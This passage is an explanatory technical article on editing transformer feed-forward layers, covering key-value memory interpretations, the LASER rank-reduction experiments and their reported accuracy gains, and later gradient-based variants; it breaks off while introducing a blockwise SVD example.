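# Editing the feed-forward layers of language models to improve reasoning accuracy

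## What a feed-forward layer does and how it can be edited

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Editing a feed-forward layer means changing its weights (the numbers set during training) or its output after training is over. Researchers have done this to make models smaller and to change individual facts. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, reported that deleting most of one feed-forward matrix can make a model answer some questions better, with no further training. Other groups have since reported gains from removing neurons, strengthening weights and weakening whole layers. One possible explanation is that feed-forward layers store statistical patterns, such as "the" following "in", and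 that these patterns sometimes outweigh a better answer computed elsewhere in the model.

### From tokens to a prediction

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers that follow as a series of additions to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

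If $h_i$ is the vector that enters a block at position $i$, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the block does this:

$$u_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i' = u_i + \mathrm{FF}(u_i)$$

The attention layer takes a weighted mix of vectors from the current and earlier positions, so it can bring "Madrid" to the position where the model predicts the token after "in". The feed-forward layer applies the same function to each position separately, so it cannot use other positions' vectors. Elhage and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model with no layers, which receives only the current token. At best, it can reproduce bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A feed-forward layer in a full model can also use information from earlier tokens, because earlier attention layers may have already copied it into the vector the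 layer receives.

The plain feed-forward layer has two matrices:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = U_{out}\, f(U_{in}\,x)$$

The input matrix $U_{in}$ expands the $d$ numbers to a longer list, usually of length $4d$. The function $f$ then acts on each entry. In the original design $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output matrix $U_{out}$ converts the list back to $d$ numbers. Each entry of the long list is a neuron, with a row of $U_{in}$ as its incoming weights and a column of $U_{out}$ as its outgoing weights. The two matrices have about $8d^2$ weights in total, compared with $4d^2$ in the attention layer, so the feed-forward layer contains two-thirds of the weights in a typical block.

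Llama and many other recent models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed under the name SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = U_{out}\,\big(\mathrm{Swish}(G\,x) \odot U_{in}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the extra matrix $G$ controls how much of each neuron's value gets through. Gated layers have three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the number of weights the same. In tests, Shazeer found that the gated layers predicted text better than the plain ones, but had no explanation for this. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), PaLM, Llama and Qwen all adopted the design. This complicates comparisons between editing studies, because the input matrix of an older model such as GPT-J has two counterparts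 in Llama. Engineers usually call these two matrices the gate and up projections, and the output matrix the down projection.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Written out neuron by neuron, the plain layer is a sum:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of the input matrix and $v_i$ the $i$-th column of the output matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read this as a lookup. The vector $k_i$ is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far. The better the match, the more of the value $v_i$ the layer adds to the residual stream, and the value raises the logits of particular next tokens.

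Geva and colleagues checked the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 of its 65,536 neurons, they collected the 25 text beginnings that activated the neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers the patterns were more often about meaning, and one neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. The researchers compared the token that each value raises most with the token that actually followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers and matched for at most 3.5% of neurons in the layers above, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

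A single neuron seldom determines a layer's prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from that of every individual neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common patterns on their own.

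Later work tied the memories to facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, and identified about four feed-forward neurons for each fact. Setting those neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject of each, which made GPT-2 XL less likely to give the right answer. They then restored the original internal values in one place at a time. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring feed-forward output in the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average,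 compared with 1.6 for attention. They also showed that a small change to one output matrix could rewrite a fact, for example so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

Recent evidence weighs against the idea that a language model stores each fact in one place. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a given fact. For most facts, they found that the set contained several layers, often not adjacent, and that at least one alternative set also worked. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLPs are Hebbians* that a layer that kept its facts in individual neurons would hold fewer of them than trained models do. In the editing studies, a model may therefore keep working after losing part of a layer because it can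 recall the same fact by another route. An improved answer after an edit is also weak evidence that the interfering behavior was stored only in the edited layer.

### What counts as reasoning

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) defines two terms that much of the later argument relies on. A distributional association is a prediction that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "to". In-context reasoning is a prediction that depends on several tokens, possibly far apart. After "John gave a book to", "the" is a good guess. If Mary appeared earlier in the text, "Mary" may be a better one, but the model has to use the context to predict it.

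Chen and colleagues admit that the distinction is a simplification, made mainly to keep the analysis tractable. It counts factual recall as reasoning. To complete "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" with "Dutch", a model must combine the person with the relation, whereas a model given only "of" might well predict "the". But this could equally be called retrieving a stored association, as they acknowledge, and Meng and colleagues place much of that retrieval in feed-forward layers. The same layers may therefore hold both the fact that a question asks for and the filler word that competes with it. This is possible if the two are stored at different depths or in different parts of a matrix, and it is a reason to distrust the claim that feed-forward layers store knowledge while attention reasons. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews the related idea that lower layers retrieve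 and upper layers reason, and treats it as a hypothesis to test.

In this literature, "reasoning" therefore ranges from naming a capital city to solving school mathematics problems that take several steps of arithmetic, as in *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, aim for "robust, transferable reasoning", and their tests include judging whether a review is positive. A gain on one of these kinds of task is little evidence of a gain on the others.

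### How weakening a layer can change an answer

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the prompt is "Madrid is located in", only two next tokens are possible, and each token's logit is the sum of what the attention layers add and what one late feed-forward layer adds.

| Invented logits | "Spain" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| From the attention layers | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| From the feed-forward layer | 0.5 | 3.5 |
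| Total | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Total with the feed-forward layer at half strength | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The unedited model gives "the" a probability of 73%. Halving the layer's strength makes "Spain" the most likely token at 62%, and switching the layer off raises that to 88%. The answer changes once the layer's strength falls below two-thirds. The edit adds no information about Madrid. It slightly reduces the support for "Spain", and works only because it reduces the support for "the" much more. If attention had contributed nothing useful, the same edit would have made some other token the most likely, right or wrong. "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain" is a good sentence, so "the" counts as an error only because the test requires the country next.

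Chen and colleagues measured a similar switch in a real model on this prompt. But weakening a middle layer does more than subtract its contribution from the final output, because that layer also feeds every layer above it.

### Four kinds of edit

The studies change feed-forward layers in four ways:

- Rank reduction replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one made from its largest components, which is what Sharma and colleagues do.
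- Pruning sets chosen neurons to zero, and Ali and colleagues choose the ones in a single layer that contribute most to the model's top-scoring token.
- Scaling up multiplies weights or activations by a number above one, such as the 1.1 that Christ and colleagues apply to selected weights in both feed-forward and attention layers of small models.
- Suppression turns down the output of a whole layer, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, do by multiplying all its neurons by a number $\lambda$, where 1 leaves the layer alone and 0 switches it off.

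Rank reduction needs some linear algebra. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sigma_1 a_1 b_1^\top + \sigma_2 a_2 b_2^\top + \cdots$$

Each component responds to one direction of input, $b_i$, and produces output in one direction, $a_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength, and the components run from strongest to weakest. The rank of a matrix is the number of components whose strength is not zero. A small case is easy to check by hand:

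$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix on the right has singular value 4 and acts only on the part of an input along $(1,1)$. The second has singular value 2 and acts only on the part along $(1,-1)$. Reducing the rank from two to one keeps the first matrix and drops the second. The input $(1,1)$ still gives $(4,4)$, but $(1,-1)$ now gives $(0,0)$ instead of $(2,-2)$. The input $(1,0)$, which lies between the two directions, now gives $(2,2)$ instead of $(3,1)$.

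By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. Distance here means the largest possible change in the output for an input of length one. In the example it is 2, the singular value of the dropped component. The same holds for matrices of any size and for any target rank. However, the theorem treats all input directions alike, while a trained layer receives some directions more often than others. If most inputs pointed along $(1,-1)$, dropping the smaller component would ruin the layer's output. Only testing can show whether a numerically small change helps or hurts the model's answers.

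Sharma and colleagues call the small components "higher-order", which doesn't mean "more important". They write $\rho$ for the fraction of the full rank that they keep. A component usually involves every neuron in the layer to some degree, so rank reduction can remove a behavior that is spread thinly across thousands of neurons, whereas pruning can only remove whole neurons, along with everything else they do.

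Some edits are permanent, and others last for a single forward pass, which is one run of the model from prompt to prediction. Rank reduction is permanent because it overwrites the stored matrix. *Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and uses a hook, a piece of code that intercepts the chosen neurons' values during the run and multiplies them. Removing the hook restores the model's original behavior.

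Multiplying a neuron's activation by 1.1 has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by 1.1. Christ and colleagues describe their weight scaling as equivalent to activation scaling in this sense, but they pick individual weights, and scaling a few of a neuron's weights is not the same as scaling its activation. A more practical difference is that a hook can be turned on for arithmetic and off for poetry, while a permanent edit affects every prompt, including those nobody looked at when choosing it. The permanent edit does have the advantage of needing no extra code when the model runs.

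## Rank reduction of a single matrix: the LASER experiments

Rank reduction requires choosing which matrix to simplify and how much of it to keep. Sharma and colleagues choose by trial and error. They reduce one matrix, test the model on a task, restore the matrix and try another, then keep the edit that scored best. They call this LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. They released a preprint in December 2023 and presented the work in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

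The tests used three language models. RoBERTa (2019) fills in missing tokens, as BERT does, while GPT-J (2021) and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (2023) predict the next token. All three are much weaker than current models.

### Searching for the best edit

An edit has three settings: the type of matrix $\tau$, the layer $\ell$, and the fraction $\rho$ of the maximum rank to keep. For each model and dataset, the search goes like this:

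1. Pick the input or the output matrix of a feed-forward layer. The method also works on attention matrices, but most of the experiments leave them out to save computing time.
2. Pick a layer, counting from 0.
3. Pick $\rho$ from 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.
4. Reduce the matrix to that fraction of its maximum rank.
5. Measure the edited model's accuracy on the validation set, which is 20% of the dataset.
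6. After trying every combination, take the most accurate edit and score it on the other 80%.

Chen and colleagues write the number of components that survive as

$$r = \lfloor \rho \cdot \min(d_{in}, d_{out}) \rfloor$$

where $d_{in}$ and $d_{out}$ are the matrix's dimensions and the brackets mean rounding down. GPT-J's input matrices measure 16,384 by 4,096, so their maximum rank is 4,096, and $\rho = 0.01$ keeps 40 components. Both the preprint and the ICLR version by Sharma and colleagues state that this edit leaves a rank of 4. That must be a slip, since 4 components would be 0.1% of the maximum, and the same passage describes a reduction of about 99%.

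A matrix stored as 40 components would need 1.2% of the original space. In the 2024 talk *Improving Reasoning in Language Models with LASER*, Misra presents the smaller memory footprint as an advantage of the method. A single edit saves little memory, because one input matrix holds only about 1.1% of GPT-J's weights. According to the project page, *LASER*, the published code doesn't save any memory.

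The search is slow. GPT-J has 28 layers (the main text gives 27, but the appendix and the Hugging Face model card list 28), so the grid contains 2 × 28 × 7 = 392 edits. The actual search was somewhat wider, because five of the winning edits use $\rho = 0.4$, which is missing from the published list. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up co-authored by Sharma, calls the exhaustive search impractical and reports a version up to 52 times faster.

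LASER also needs labelled examples to choose its three settings, although it does no training. For CounterFact, the largest of the datasets, it uses about 13,000 labelled prompts. The published code uses the first 20% of each dataset for this, according to the copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms. Sharma and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the improvement needs "no additional parameters or data", but changed this to the more accurate "minimal additional parameters and data" in the ICLR proceedings.

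### Results on eight datasets

Three of the datasets have open-ended answers. CounterFact covers facts about people, places and works, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. WikidataQA, from the BigBench collection, has similar facts to complete, such as a country that borders Gabon. HotPotQA has harder questions with longer answers. On these datasets the model generates text, and the response counts as correct if it contains the expected answer. On CounterFact, GPT-J generates only one token, so an answer that begins with "the" is marked wrong, while Llama 2 generates up to ten tokens and can still reach the right word.

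In the other five tasks, the model's answer is the label it gives the highest probability from a short list. For FEVER, the model judges whether claims are true or false. For Bias in Bios, it reads short biographies and predicts the person's gender in one task and profession in another. Sharma and colleagues turned TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into true-or-false judgements on individual answers. For epistemic reasoning, also from BigBench, the model decides whether one sentence about what people know or believe follows from another.

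The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edit, with the loss in brackets. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 17.3 → 19.3 (5.78 → 5.43) | 13.1 → 24.0 (5.78 → 5.05) | 35.6 → 37.6 (3.61 → 3.49) |
| HotPotQA | 6.1 → 6.7 (10.99 → 10.53) | 19.6 → 19.5 (3.40 → 3.39) | 16.5 → 17.2 (3.15 → 2.97) |
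| FEVER | 50.0 → 52.3 (2.50 → 1.76) | 50.2 → 56.2 (1.24 → 1.27) | 59.3 → 64.5 (1.02 → 0.91) |
| Bios, gender | 87.5 → 93.7 (0.87 → 1.13) | 70.9 → 97.5 (3.86 → 4.20) | 75.5 → 88.4 (3.48 → 2.93) |
| Bios, profession | 64.5 → 72.5 (4.91 → 6.44) | 75.6 → 82.1 (4.64 → 4.91) | 85.0 → 86.7 (4.19 → 4.05) |
| TruthfulQA | 56.2 → 56.2 (1.60 → 1.42) | 54.9 → 55.6 (1.02 → 1.01) | 50.5 → 56.2 (0.95 → 1.04) |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 41.8 (9.39 → 6.80) | 37.1 → 38.3 (0.74 → 0.62) | 44.8 → 63.4 (0.78 → 0.73) |
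| WikidataQA | 28.0 → 30.7 (9.07 → 7.69) | 51.8 → 65.9 (3.52 → 2.86) | 59.5 → 62.0 (2.40 → 2.31) |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases. It stayed the same for RoBERTa on TruthfulQA and fell by 0.1 points for GPT-J on HotPotQA. The median gain was 3.7 points, and five gains were above 10. The advertised figures come from the top of this range. The project page mentions improvements of 20 to 30 percentage points "at times", but only GPT-J's gain on gender is that large. In an abstract for the conference poster, Sharma and colleagues report gains of up to 80% over the original performance. That matches GPT-J on CounterFact, where accuracy rose from 13.1% to 24.0%, a relative gain of 83%.

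Some of the small gains could be chance. About 4,700 TruthfulQA items remain for the final test, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, as large as GPT-J's gain. Its gain of 1.2 points on epistemic reasoning is also about one standard error, because that test set has only 1,600 items. A later rerun suggests that the exact edit matters little on TruthfulQA. Sharma and colleagues had reduced the input matrix of layer 7 in GPT-J and scored 55.6%. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) applied LASER to layer 27 instead and tested it on 500 items. Reducing either the input or the output matrix gave a score of 56.0%.

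In six cases, all on datasets with a fixed list of labels, accuracy rose while loss got worse. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the labels, whereas loss depends on the probability of the right label among all the tokens the model could produce. GPT-J's result on gender is the clearest example. After the edit, it ranked "male" and "female" correctly for nearly every biography, but its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20, meaning that the typical probability of the correct word fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. This happens partly because the search selects edits for accuracy, not loss. Better scores on such tasks may not mean better reasoning.

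Sharma and colleagues also tried LASER outside language, on a small transformer they had trained on a million optimal games of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 50.67% to 53%, and its average return rose from 0.575 to 0.965 out of 10. They give no error bars, so a rise of 2.3 points is weak evidence that the effect extends beyond text. They suggest that the effect may be specific to text or may need a larger model. The agent has six layers according to the main text but five according to the appendix.

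### Which matrices the search chose

Each entry below gives the matrix and layer that the best edit changed, and the fraction of the maximum rank that it kept. Layer numbers run from 0 to 11 in RoBERTa, 0 to 27 in GPT-J and 0 to 31 in Llama 2.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | input, 8, 80% | input, 27, 1% | input, 28, 5% |
| HotPotQA | output, 2, 40% | input, 27, 10% | input, 27, 20% |
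| FEVER | input, 3, 40% | input, 24, 1% | input, 30, 20% |
| Bios, gender | input, 9, 90% | input, 14, 1% | input, 24, 1% |
| Bios, profession | input, 3, 90% | input, 18, 1% | output, 30, 40% |
| TruthfulQA | input, 0, 1% | input, 7, 80% | input, 30, 5% |
| Epistemic reasoning | output, 1, 40% | input, 26, 1% | output, 28, 1% |
| WikidataQA | input, 7, 40% | input, 27, 1% | input, 27, 1% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the best edits are usually to the input matrix and in later layers. The preference for the input matrix holds in all three models and accounts for 20 of the 24 edits. The preference for later layers holds only in the two larger models, Llama 2 and GPT-J. Every Llama 2 edit is in the last quarter of the model, and all but one of GPT-J's are in the second half. In RoBERTa, five of the eight edits are in the first half, and seven keep at least 40% of the rank. RoBERTa's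 smaller size or its different training task could explain the difference, but the experiments don't separate the two.

For Llama 2, "input matrix" could mean either of two matrices in its gated layers. The instructions on Ecosyste.ms list the layer's first matrix separately from a third one that some models use for entry-by-entry multiplication. This suggests that the Llama 2 edits changed the gate, $G$. If so, they are a different operation from the GPT-J edits, which are also called "input matrix" edits.

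The best edit also changes with the task. In every model, the best layer to edit for predicting gender differed from the best layer for predicting profession, even though both tasks use the same biographies. Only two of the 24 edits are the same, those for GPT-J on CounterFact and WikidataQA. The results table therefore shows how 23 different edited models perform on the tasks they were edited for, not whether the three original models improved in general.

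### GPT-J and CounterFact in detail

Most of the evidence about how LASER works comes from testing GPT-J on CounterFact. Misra gave two reasons for this choice on the Microsoft Research podcast *Abstracts* (Huizinga, Ash and Misra, 2024). GPT-J's training data, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could check how often a fact appears in it, and CounterFact includes several wordings of each question.

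For this pairing, the LASER experiments reduced the rank of every type of matrix in every layer by amounts from 10% to 99.75% and recorded the loss. Even drastic reductions to the attention matrices had little effect. For the feed-forward matrices, the effect depended on depth. Removing more components raised the loss in the early layers but lowered it from around layer 20 onward, most clearly in the input matrices.

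The best single edit keeps 1% of the input matrix in layer 27 and raises accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% (13.3% and 24.1% elsewhere in the paper), so the edited model still fails about three prompts out of four. Layer 27 is the last one, so an edit there is close to the simple subtraction in the Madrid example. Loss falls from 5.78 to 5.05, which means that the typical probability of the right answer rises from 0.3% to 0.6%.

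Sharma and colleagues write that the set of correct answers "only grows" as they remove more components, so a question answered correctly after a mild reduction stays correct after a severe one. This is evidence against the idea that the edit changes answers at random and happens to fix more than it breaks. But the pattern can hold only up to a point, because the appendix shows accuracy dipping once the reduction reaches 99.95%, which leaves about two components.

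The edit also made answers more consistent. Among the facts that GPT-J already got right, the share it answered correctly in every wording rose by about 24.8 percentage points.

Editing several layers reportedly raised accuracy further, from 24.0% to 29.2%. The researchers searched from the last layer backwards, starting with the most severe reductions, and added edits one after another. But both versions of the paper describe 29.2% as top-10 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if it is among the model's ten most likely tokens, while 24.0% is top-1 accuracy, which requires the answer to come first. If the labels are right, the two figures aren't comparable and the 5.2-point gain is meaningless. It seems more likely that one figure is mislabelled, since the researchers subtract one from the other, but the text doesn't confirm this.

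The edits that improved accuracy also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, and a perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. On the Pile, it rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when the researchers reduced an input matrix and to 4.9 when they reduced an output matrix. According to the main text, they measured this on training data, but the appendix refers to a separate evaluation set. They suggest that rescaling the model's probabilities might reverse the increase, but they didn't test this. We would expect a small average increase if the edit mostly lowers the probability of words like "the", which are often right in ordinary text.

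### Rare facts

To see which facts the edit recovered, Sharma and colleagues counted the passages in the Pile that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. They grouped the questions by whether they had fewer than 50 such passages, 50 to 1,000, or more. The gain was largest for the rarest facts.

They infer that GPT-J had learned these facts weakly and that the edit made them accessible. The pattern fits the competition between a specific answer and a generic word. If the model has seen a fact thousands of times, the answer's logit can be high enough to beat "the", whereas the answer to a rarely seen fact may rank second until something lowers the logit of "the". The counts are only a proxy for how often the model saw a fact, because a passage can mention a person and a language without stating that the person speaks it, and another can express the fact in words that the count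 misses.

### What the small components contain

The next experiment reversed the edit. Sharma and colleagues removed the large components of the matrix, kept the small ones, and tested GPT-J on the questions it had answered correctly only after LASER. With the full matrix, the model had mostly answered these questions with common words such as "the" and "of". With only the small components, it sometimes still gave such words and sometimes gave a wrong answer of the right kind.

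| Prompt | Large components only | Small components only |
|---|---|---|
| The original language of Hussar Ballad is | Russian | Portuguese |
| Saeed Akhtar Mirza is originally from | Mumbai | Pakistan |
| Emmanuelle Devos's profession is a | Actor | Teacher |
| The twin city of Wellington is | Sydney | Of |
| Kharkiv is a twin city of | Warsaw | The |

They then measured how close the model's answers were in meaning to the correct ones. On average, the answers from the small components alone were closer than those from the full matrix. For example, if the correct answer is "Russian", the wrong answer "Portuguese" is closer in meaning than "the".

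From this they hypothesised that one matrix often encodes several conflicting answers. The large components favour the correct answer, the small components favour another of the same type, and the combination produces a generic word, which they call an "average answer". Removing the small components would then end the conflict. The researchers describe LASER as denoising, meaning it removes random or erroneous content and leaves the useful part.

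It isn't obvious why a conflict between "Dutch" and "French" should produce "the". Adding two sets of logits doesn't create support for a third word. The hypothesis works if the generic word is the second choice of both sides, as in these invented logits:

| Invented logits | "Dutch" | "French" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the large components | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| From the small components | 0 | 4 | 3 |
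| Total | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The large components alone give "Dutch", the small ones alone give "French", and the two together give "the". In a real input matrix, the contributions don't simply add up, because the function $f$ acts on the result before the output matrix does. The same principle applies, but the sizes of the contributions can differ.

A simpler account of the other cases is that the small components only add support for "the". Removing them would then also uncover "Dutch", and keeping only them would give "the". Chen and colleagues prefer this account and treat the removed part as a store of generic next words. The Wellington and Kharkiv examples fit it better, while the Hussar Ballad example fits the idea of conflicting answers. Sharma and colleagues say the small components can produce wrong answers of the right type, but they call their evidence for this anecdotal. They also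 looked only at questions that LASER had corrected, where removing the small components helps by definition. Their analysis therefore doesn't show how often the same components support a correct answer elsewhere.

Neither account explains how the unhelpful content got there. Ash suggested in the podcast that it might come from noisy or low-quality training text, in which case removing components from the model could have roughly the same effect as removing bad text before training.

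### Is the gain specific to small components?

Two further tests on GPT-J and CounterFact suggest that the improvement does not depend entirely on the SVD. In one, Sharma and colleagues removed the layer. The model could then perform better than with the full matrix, though worse than with the low-rank version. Part of the benefit therefore comes from removing the layer's contribution, and the components that LASER keeps add a further benefit.

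The other test replaced rank reduction with magnitude pruning, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Accuracy again rose when the researchers pruned later feed-forward layers, and they describe the improvement as similar. Pruning small weights differs from removing small components, since every component spreads over many weights, large and small. If both edits help, the explanation can't depend entirely on how the SVD divides the matrix. Both would help if the late layer as a whole supported generic words and either edit weakened that support. The researchers leave the comparison on other datasets to future work.

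One might still suspect that the discarded components were practically empty. Sharma and colleagues checked this with the effective rank, which estimates how many components a matrix really uses. The calculation divides each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives a list of fractions $p_i$, and then takes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. The values 4 and 2, from the earlier two-by-two example, give 1.89. In GPT-J, the later feed-forward matrices had a lower effective rank than the earlier ones. Their effective rank was still far above the rank that LASER left, so the edit removes a large part of what the matrix does.

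The shape of the matrix helps to explain this. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compare trained matrices with random ones. If the ratio of a random matrix's shorter side to its longer side is $q$, theory predicts singular values between $1-\sqrt{q}$ and $1+\sqrt{q}$, up to a common scale. For GPT-J's input matrices $q$ is ¼, so before training the weakest component has about a third of the strength of the strongest. Training changes these values, but the small ones are still small only relative to the others. In *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models*, discarding only the weakest 30% of the components in layer 27 caused a reconstruction error of 0.31 to 0.35, where 0 would be a perfect copy, whereas the typical GPT-J edit discards 99%.

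Staats and colleagues also tested whether small components matter. They divided the components of each matrix in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model into ten equal groups by size, then removed one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth damaged text prediction more than removing a tenth from the middle. They also fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest components before fine-tuning made almost no difference to the final accuracy, but removing the same components afterwards reduced it sharply.

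These results count against the view that small components are noise in general. They don't contradict the LASER results, because Staats and colleagues edited many matrices at once, while LASER edits the one matrix where a search has found a benefit. Staats and colleagues' own explanation is that fine-tuning stores much of what it adds in the small components, and that Sharma and colleagues saw gains because they did no fine-tuning before the edit. Staats and colleagues warn that rank reduction could therefore remove a model's safety training. They are extrapolating from BERT on yes-or-no questions, but the warning is a reason to test a chat model for more than accuracy after such an edit.

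## Later rank-reduction methods and their results

Later methods shorten LASER's search or replace its single SVD per matrix with something more flexible. Sreeram and colleagues do both in *Compress to Impress* (October 2025). Two other groups use tensors, which are arrays of numbers with more than two dimensions. All three groups report gains over LASER, but the gains are mostly small and only on models from 2019 and 2021.

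### Ranking matrices by their gradients

During training, a procedure called the backward pass computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. For a matrix $W$, these derivatives form a matrix of the same shape, $G = \partial L/\partial W$ (unrelated to the gate matrix in Llama's layers). Sreeram and colleagues turn it into one number for each SVD component. They write

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

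where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the output and input directions that appeared earlier as $a_i$ and $b_i$. Raising $\sigma_i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, with the directions held fixed, adds $\epsilon\, u_i v_i^\top$ to the matrix. To get the change in the loss, multiply the change in each weight by that weight's derivative and add up the results:

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \sum_{a,b} G_{ab}\,(u_i)_a (v_i)_b = \epsilon\; u_i^\top G\, v_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G\, v_i$$

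A single backward pass gives $G$ for every matrix in the model, so nobody has to edit a matrix to get its score. The ranking then works like this:

1. Run 100 labelled examples forward and backward through the model.
2. For each feed-forward matrix, compute the derivatives for the twenty smallest components.
3. Add up the negative ones.
4. Search only the five matrices with the most negative totals (seven in some runs).

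### The sign of the derivative

Step 3 seems backwards. Gradient descent moves each singular value against its derivative, so a negative derivative makes the singular value grow. Removing a component changes the loss by about $-\sigma_i\,\partial L/\partial\sigma_i$, so the loss increases if the derivative is negative.

The two-by-two matrix from the introduction, with singular values 4 and 2, shows the problem. Suppose the loss is minus the sum of the two off-diagonal entries, so it starts at −2. Its derivative with respect to each singular value is −1 for the larger component and +1 for the smaller one. Dropping the larger component raises the loss to 2, while dropping the smaller one, which has the positive derivative, lowers it to −4.

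Sreeram and colleagues state the opposite rule, that large negative values suggest pruning and positive ones suggest keeping the component. Their lemma, its proof and their practical instructions all define $G$ as the ordinary derivative of a loss, with no change of sign. In their NeurIPS slides, they look for gradients that are "pushing the singular values towards zero", which is a sensible criterion but doesn't show which sign they used. The paper doesn't link to any code that could settle the matter.

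The sign may be only a slip in the write-up. The program may have differentiated the log-probability of the correct answer, which would reverse the sign, or the researchers may have been thinking of the update $-G$. If the experiments followed the rule as written, they favoured matrices whose smallest components were helping. The method could still work, because the ranking only selects candidates and the search then measures the accuracy of each edit. The derivative is a rough guide because it describes a tiny change to one component, while many of the edits remove 99% of the components at once.

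The sign can't be determined from the results either. With a single SVD and LASER's validation set, the ranking led to the same accuracy as LASER on four of the eight GPT-J datasets. LASER's best edits for those four were all in the last two layers, so a rule that always proposed those layers would have done equally well on them. The input matrices of both layers were also among the five candidates for FEVER, though the edit finally chosen was elsewhere. On predicting gender, the ranking evidently missed LASER's choice, layer 14, and accuracy reached 81.0% instead of 97.5%. Sreeram and colleagues don't compare their ranking with the opposite rule or with five matrices picked at random.

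The derivatives show that the smallest components have a considerable effect. In the matrix that the method edited for FEVER, ten of the twenty most negative derivatives belonged to the twenty smallest of 4,096 components. Another of the twenty belonged to the largest component, which rank reduction always keeps.

### A separate SVD for each block of rows

The other change is to the SVD. An SVD finds the directions that best fit all the rows of a matrix together. In an input matrix each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, and Sreeram and colleagues suspect that different groups of neurons use different directions. They cut the matrix into $K$ blocks of consecutive rows, reduce the rank of each block separately, and stack the blocks again. Here is a matrix for which this works perfectly:

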